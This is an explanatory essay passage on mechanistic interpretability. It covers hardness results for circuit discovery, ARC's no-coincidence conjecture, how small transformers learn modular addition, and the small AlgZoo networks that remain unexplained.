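Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires, has actual theorems about analysing networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, looked at a basic step in mechanistic interpretability, finding the part of a network that is responsible for a behaviour. Their networks consist of layers of ReLU neurons with a yes-or-no output, and a circuit is any subset of the neurons together with the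 connections between them. They define two problems:

- **Minimum locally sufficient circuit:** given a network, one input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?
- **Minimum globally sufficient circuit:** given a network and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input?

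In the exclusive-or network, for example, the first hidden neuron is enough for the input (1,0), but all four inputs together need both neurons.

An analyst can check a network of that size by hand, but 100 neurons have about 10^30 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for either would also give a fast method for a huge family of difficult puzzles. A method is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems. This assumption, known as P ≠ NP, is needed to conclude that neither problem has a fast method.

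One of the proofs turns a puzzle about friendships into a network. The puzzle asks whether a group of people includes k who are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with as many neurons as there are people and friendships, plus two. They set the weights so that it has a sufficient circuit of

k + k(k−1)/2 + 2

neurons exactly when the group includes k mutual friends. For three friends, the circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. Anyone with a fast way to find small circuits in every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

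An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the explosion in running time depends only on some quantity that stays small in practice. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

f(k) · n^c

where n is the size of the problem, k is the small quantity, c is a constant and f can grow as fast as it likes. If k were the number of layers, for example, circuits would be easy to find in shallow networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, rule this out, again under a standard assumption. Their result covers the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit, even when all of these are small together.

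Looking for a circuit that is only nearly the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. No family of fast methods can guarantee one within any percentage the user chooses, even if smaller percentages are allowed more running time. The same limits apply to several kinds of method that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the size of the smallest.

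The 2025 paper covers many other questions that analysts ask. The table shows some of the results for particular inputs, not for all possible inputs.

| What the analyst looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that reproduces the output by itself | Hard, also to approximate |
| The smallest set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | Hard, also to approximate |
| The smallest set of neurons to patch for a desired output | Hard, also to approximate |
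| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a suspect group | Hard, but tractable if the group is small |
| Neurons that are active for one set of inputs and not for another | Tractable |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Tractable |

Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit of the last kind quasi-minimal. To find one, an analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the circuit, though others may be superfluous. One well-known tool for finding circuits automatically works similarly, removing each component whose loss makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why such tools often return circuits that have unnecessary parts or that stop matching the network on inputs outside the test set. Finding a circuit that matches the network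 on every input is harder still, and belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists place above NP.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every network, but the networks on which a method fails could be as contrived as the ones that encode friendship puzzles. There is no obvious reason for a network trained on photographs or text to resemble those. Training doesn't pick networks at random either, so even a theorem about typical random networks wouldn't establish how hard trained networks are to analyse. Trained networks are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible networks, and could be easier or harder to analyse than most.

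People often solve NP-hard problems in practice. One of the best known is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Programs for this problem work reasonably well, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into it so that analysts can use these programs. The 2024 paper also mentions that training networks for ever more complex human-like tasks is intractable in theory. Engineers have nevertheless trained networks to do many such tasks.

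Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because little is known about which circuit problems are easy. They accept that some trained networks might have a structure that makes general methods work, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing tools often find unfaithful circuits or give conflicting results. That evidence is fairly weak. The tools may be crude, or, as Lucius said about the study of GPT-2, researchers may have divided the network into the wrong parts. The theorems also treat single neurons as the parts. Moreover, an explanation doesn't need the smallest possible circuit, and several different circuits may work equally well.

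Potts was right that networks are closed and deterministic, but the theorems show that being able to see and change everything inside a network doesn't necessarily make questions about it easy to answer.

Cryptography provides an even starker worst case. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that a network can be obfuscated so that no efficient analysis would find some of its structure. We therefore can't expect an efficient method of analysis to work on every possible network. This doesn't settle whether ordinary training ever hides structure this well without anyone intending it.

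### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) offers a more hopeful idea. The center, which works on the theory of AI safety, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, mathematicians expect 10% of the decimal digits of π to be 3s. If the figure were 11%, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. A trained network is surprising in a similar way, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. Because the center believes the principle, it believes this low loss has an explanation, and it wants to find a complete one.

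To state the principle exactly, the center uses reversible circuits. (These are circuits in the ordinary computing sense, made of logic gates, and not parts of a neural network.) Every gate in a reversible circuit can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. Let C be such a circuit, with inputs and outputs of 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs with this ending. If C shuffled its inputs at random, each of them would have a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output with the same ending, so the chance that none of them did would be about

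(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs would each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so the expected number of hits is 1,024. The chance of no hits is below 1 in 10^444. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns n final zeros into n final ones.

The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

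- For every C with the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, and the second condition prevents V from accepting everything. An earlier version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits and the property of outputting 1 on every input. The center dropped that version partly because V could have met the conditions by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation.

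The advice can be weaker than a proof, because V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property by luck. V must accept all the ones that have it, so it probably has to accept "it leaves the first n bits unchanged" as sufficient advice, even though circuits that fit this description often lack the property.

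If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and many doubt the weaker conjecture too. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025), argues that with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Under that assumption, refuting any of those versions would refute the original.

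Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour comes with structure that analysis can detect. If it is false, they say, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. The Alignment Research Center says that a refutation might make it stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and look for a new research direction. It also admits that the exact statement could be true or false for an uninteresting reason. The center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. It may never be possible to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

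The conjecture is also about logic circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson have taken a first step towards a version for neural networks. Their rare property is that no input in a certain set gives an output whose numbers are all negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that wide, deep networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above zero, and the outputs of a ReLU network for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU brings its average to zero and fixes this. But these networks are random, so any result about them would be only indirect evidence about trained ones.

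Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't give most people what they want from an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use it to estimate how the network behaves. Holism would be wrong in principle about such a network, but the explanation wouldn't help a person follow how the network works.

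Even if the conjecture is true and the advice exists, finding it could be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to address this by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. This could avoid the cryptographic problem, which arises when an analyst has only the finished network.

The center expects every explanation to leave something unexplained. In one of its examples, a rough calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. The reason might be that only the first ten bits matter, and that about 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. An explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter, but nothing explains the 49%, which can be found only by running the 1,024 cases. Wolfram could accept this. He disagrees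 with the center about how much of a trained network can be explained, like the fact that only ten bits matter, and how much can only be computed, like the 49%.

The Alignment Research Center has little evidence of its own on this so far. It can predict the average output of some small networks from their weights, but it says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. It adds that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

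## Modular addition: a small network explained in full

While the Alignment Research Center wants explanations that an algorithm can check, other researchers have looked for ones that a person can follow. Their best-known success is explaining a small transformer that does modular addition. Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, just as three hours after 10 on a 12-hour clock is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do this for p = 113 and then worked out the method it uses.

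### A sudden improvement

The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. Its output is the answer with the highest score. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and roughly 227,000 weights.

There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so training favours solutions with small weights.

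The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the test questions, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022.

### Addition by rotation

Imagine the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. To add two numbers, we add their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network uses several such circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, and k is called the frequency. The method has three steps:

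1. The network turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles, for a few values of k.
2. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each candidate answer c, it turns the result back by c's angle, takes the cosine and adds up the cosines from all the circles.

The score of c is therefore

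score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

A cosine has its largest value, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. When c is the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns on every circle.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2. On the circle with k = 1, the cosine and sine are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The identities give

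cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22
sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is exactly where 2 sits on that circle. With all three frequencies, the scores are:

| c | a + b − c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
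| 4 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and using them all would give the right answer 56 points and every other answer −0.5. The network used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, since only the right answer scores a full 1, but some wrong answers would score almost as much. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores brings its total close to 0, while the right answer gets 2. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4 and one that is wrong by 16 scores 2.6.

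*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that a few frequencies are enough in general. Suppose a network uses m frequencies picked at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, with ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough, and ten would be enough if p were a thousand times larger. The number of frequencies that trained networks use also grows roughly with the logarithm of p.

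### Checking the account against the network

To check that the network uses this method, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in the weights and activations. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of their total size. The neuron activity that these weights pick up follows the sine or cosine of a + b, as the second step requires, and this fit explains 93% to 98% of its variation. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores.

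When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss got much worse, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the method doesn't explain was mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

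The explanation is still not quite complete. A simple formula with one frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well, but it fits the other 79 less well. In a network trained on 80% of the questions, the cosines explained only 64% of the variation in the scores.

Even so, this is a clear counterexample to the strongest form of holism. The network's knowledge is distributed as Ramsey, Stich and Garon described. No weight stores the fact that 5 + 4 = 9, frequency 14 alone involves at least 44 neurons, and every answer depends on all five frequencies. Yet the network's method can be written in a few lines, and the role of each frequency in it is easy to state. We can't tell from one network how often distributed weights implement a method this short.

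### What happened before the jump

Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues see what training was doing while the test results looked flat. They measured the loss in copies of the network saved earlier in training, first keeping only the five frequencies. They then removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training questions, which shows how far the network relies on memorized answers rather than on the frequencies.

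For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, because the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric method. Between 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new method. The test loss dropped suddenly only at this stage, after the network had already learned the method.

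This fits what happened when they changed the training. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked. When trained on 60% or more of the questions, the networks generalised straight away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that works with smaller weights. That idea correctly predicted a new effect, ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on far fewer examples.

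I think this is some of the best evidence for the explanation, because nobody could have seen the gradual switch by looking only at the network's answers.

The measurements depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have used them to predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and found that similar networks can use a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that it treated both numbers equally. The second kind can't easily multiply a cosine by a sine. Instead, it takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle. All the pairs with the same sum have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding which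 line, or which thin slice of the pizza around it, the point falls in. The score becomes

score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor shrinks the score when a and b are far apart on the circle. If they are opposite, the halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, so a single circle can't distinguish their sums. Using several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the example with p = 7, the right answer scores 1.75 by the pizza method, and the best wrong answer scores 0.22.

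For a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 33% of the answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the pizza method predicts. With three circles, it got 91% right. When they gradually strengthened the attention from one network to the next, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method.

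They also found networks that fit neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and around 10% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. They left the others for future study.

Later work suggests that clocks and pizzas are less different than they seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs to the neurons for one frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, the formula for the scores can stay the same, but the original account of the middle step, in which attention does much of the multiplying, needs to change.

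*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes one general method behind all these variants, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both sets. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, but a neuron can still narrow the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the number in all of them.

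This description held for networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. When the researchers replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the networks usually stayed accurate. But the description leaves out how each network carries out the steps, which is where the clock and pizza accounts differed.

### Two explanations of the same network

The disagreement over a related task was more serious. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things that combine in pairs according to a few simple rules. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other.

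In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on this task and argued that the networks use a general version of the clock. Each rearrangement can be represented by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices combines their rearrangements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On the paper's account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the c whose matrix matches the product. Two families of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not harm the network's performance.

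Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They found neurons that test conditions such as "object 5 ends up in first place". The contributions from a and b cancel out if and only if the condition holds, and 25 such conditions are enough to identify any rearrangement. If this explanation is right, a negative sum should be as informative as a positive one, but ReLU sets negative sums to zero. They therefore replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the size of a negative number, and the loss fell, even though the networks had never trained with that function.

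Both teams had supporting experiments, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each had found only part of the method. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each neuron uses a pair of these points.

They also used a stricter test. As in the no-coincidence conjecture, a checking program receives advice, which here is the explanation. It returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Trying every input would give the exact figure, so an explanation is useful only if it lets the program reach a good guarantee faster. For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time. The explanation based on facts about positions never guaranteed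 anything above zero. (This is weak evidence against it, because the way they turned it into a program may have been too pessimistic.)

The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Many of these departed from the proposed method, so the test had revealed real gaps in the researchers' understanding. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network that couldn't have been using the method those interventions were meant to confirm, and got similar results. Even for a network this small, an explanation can pass several sensible experiments and still be incomplete.

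### Why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in some detail why gradient descent finds solutions built from waves, for networks with one hidden layer and no attention. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows exponentially faster than the others. This explains why each neuron ends up with a single frequency, and why networks with different starting weights can end up with different frequencies.

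The main proofs by He and colleagues concern neurons that square their input. Squaring cos x + cos y produces the term 2 cos x cos y, which equals cos(x + y) + cos(x − y). The method needs cos(x + y), and the rest is noise. Neurons with the same frequency have their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network adds their outputs. They compare this to a majority vote.

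*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory of this kind assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. It instead derives the waves from statistics of the training examples, and the same analysis can predict the structure that forms in a network learning exclusive-or. Theorists have also extended the results to other groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron in a two-layer network almost always settles on one irreducible representation, a family of matrices that doesn't break down into smaller ones. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks tend to learn families of smaller matrices first. The effect is slight when the task combines only two elements, which may be why Chughtai and colleagues saw no consistent order.

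On these tasks, gradient descent reliably leads to a method that people can follow, partly because of the tasks themselves. Modular addition has a symmetry, since adding 1 to both a and the answer gives another correct sum, and waves are the natural way to describe functions with that symmetry.

### What the analysts knew beforehand

Mathematicians knew about this symmetry and had the tools to exploit it long before anyone trained a network on the task. Once Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating patterns in the activations, a Fourier transform, the standard way to split a pattern into waves, revealed most of the structure. They could also check their account on every possible input. Stander and colleagues list similar advantages in their own work and say the work was still quite challenging. Nobody has equivalent tools for recognising a pedestrian or continuing a story, although researchers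 have since found trigonometric addition inside language models.

Some questions remain open even here. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a separate input learns all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. If it has another layer, or can learn its own encoding of the numbers, it learns only a handful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* shows how to cause this switch but does not explain why it happens or establish how many neurons a network needs for each frequency.

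## Networks of a few hundred parameters that remain unexplained

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has roughly 227,000 parameters. Some networks with fewer than 500 have proved harder to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, as a challenge to other researchers. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. It more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

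### Two neurons and two numbers

These are recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one number at a time. At each step, the network uses the same weights to combine the new number with its hidden activations from the step before. After the last number, it scores each position and outputs the one with the highest score.

The smallest version has two hidden neurons and takes in two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC worked out by hand a set of weights that always gives the right answer. If a and b are the activations of the two neurons and x is the new number, each step computes

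new a = ReLU(−a + b + x)
new b = ReLU(a − b − x)

and the final scores are a − b for position 0 and b − a for position 1. (ARC counts positions from 0.) With the inputs 3 and then 1, the network does this:

| Input | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| 1 | ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 | ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2 |

The scores are −2 and +2, so the network correctly chooses position 1. If the inputs arrive in the other order, a ends at 2 and b at 0, and the network chooses position 0. The first step stores the first number in a if it is positive and in b if it is negative. The second step compares it with the second number, so that one neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number is larger and the other with the amount by which it is smaller.

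### Estimating accuracy from the weights

Training produced a less tidy network of the same design, with 10 parameters, that gets about 1 in 13,000 random pairs wrong. ARC wanted to explain why its accuracy is so high. ARC's unusual idea of an explanation is a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its weights instead of measured on samples. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, estimating 10% accuracy for a network that chooses between ten positions requires no analysis.

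A researcher at the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the center has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, and 60 of the 100 we test do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator might start from 50%, assume the numbers are unrelated, and correct only for the 100 tested, which would raise its estimate by about ten parts in a billion.

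ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to compare them with random sampling, by asking which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computing. The other is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*. It measures in bits how surprising the network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. An explanation also has a cost of its own, because it points to facts about the network that could have been otherwise:

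total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the output on each of the 256 possible inputs is treated as a separate coin flip, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to 1 + 256 × log2(4/3), or about 107 bits. But one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, so the OR of the two has to be TRUE. Checking this pattern gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

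ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking one setting of the weights out of a thousand takes roughly ten bits. Under this standard, if a network has memorised a list of facts and no explanation has lower surprise than the list, the list is a good enough explanation.

### The networks that ARC understands

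For the 10-parameter network, ARC looked at the difference between the two scores. Because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the possible pairs of inputs divide into six regions, and in each region the difference is a₀ times the first number minus a₁ times the second. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ need to be equal, but they match only to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11). This mismatch creates two slivers where the network gives the wrong answer. Together they make up 1 part in 2π × 2,048, which gives the figure of 1 in 13,000.

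| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of 4 recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in 4 regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to 1 part in 2^11, in 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits is about the right estimate of the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The calculation also needed only a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

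The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one at a time soon becomes impractical. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. To explain it, ARC had to find approximate symmetries that let it handle several regions together. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis let ARC build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

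### The network that ARC doesn't understand

The 432-parameter network takes in ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. At four bytes per parameter, it takes up about 1.7 kilobytes. Hendrycks and his co-author argued that a person can only work with an explanation that fits into about a kilobyte. The whole network is hardly bigger than that, so its size can't be what makes it hard to explain.

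ARC made some progress by looking for groups of neurons with few strong connections to the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. Their sum is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative), and neuron 4 by itself is the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 build on this pair. Each of them gives a maximum minus the latest number, but the maximum covers different numbers:

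- Neuron 7 uses all the numbers so far.
- Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one.
- Neuron 1 leaves out the number two before the latest one.

If we round the weights to whole numbers, as ARC's description does, and feed in 4, 5 and 1, the activations are:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
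| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 4 because the maximum, 5, is 4 more than the latest number. Neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so its maximum is 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the first number, which doesn't change the maximum. ARC calls these leave-one-out maximum features. They are useful here because leaving out any number except the largest doesn't change the maximum, and leaving out the largest gives the second-largest.

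ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. That network needs 22 hidden neurons, so the trained network, which has 16, can't be a copy of it. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of those are densely connected to one another. The formulas for the other five are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. Nobody could use these five formulas to work out that the trained network is 95.3% accurate, rather than 80% or 99%.

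The network may be hard to explain partly because it has so few neurons. An engineer with 22 neurons can give each one a distinct function, but the trained network had only 16 for the task, and training didn't reward keeping their functions separate.

### What readers found

ARC set the challenge of finding a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. To check that a method's estimate isn't right just by chance, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered copies.

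At least two readers worked on the problem. One commented on ARC's post that the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This approximation explained 99.2% of the variation, but only about 95% for some subsets. The reader had not looked at the other neurons in detail and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

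The other reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network got every answer right, so its mistakes must be caused by the other eight numbers. With only two nonzero inputs, the hidden activations move along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

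This is starting to look like a method a person could follow, a bit like the circles that networks use for modular addition. ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but that an estimate would have to deduce these patterns from the weights, whereas Keane had observed many of them by running the network. Keane then noticed that after a large input, the set of active neurons at each step is fairly predictable. Once we know which neurons are active, ReLU no longer matters and all the later steps combine into a single linear calculation. But the calculation differs for each arrangement of the two largest numbers, and Keane has not turned it into an estimate of accuracy.

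As of early December 2026, no person or AI system appears to have published a full solution. This is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how many people have tried, or whether anyone has had a strong AI model work on it for long.

### Explanations that become proofs

A proof is a stricter test of an explanation than an estimate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no ordinary neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head copies whatever it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For example, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38.

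Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A proof has to assume the worst about everything it doesn't explain. They tried 102 strategies, and three of them show the general pattern:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs all 17 million sequences | 2^47 | 99.92% |
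| Cubic | The network's separate paths, each checked by brute force | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention grows steadily with the number | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force because a network of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences that contain at most three different values, all taken from the original. The accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points below the brute-force figure.

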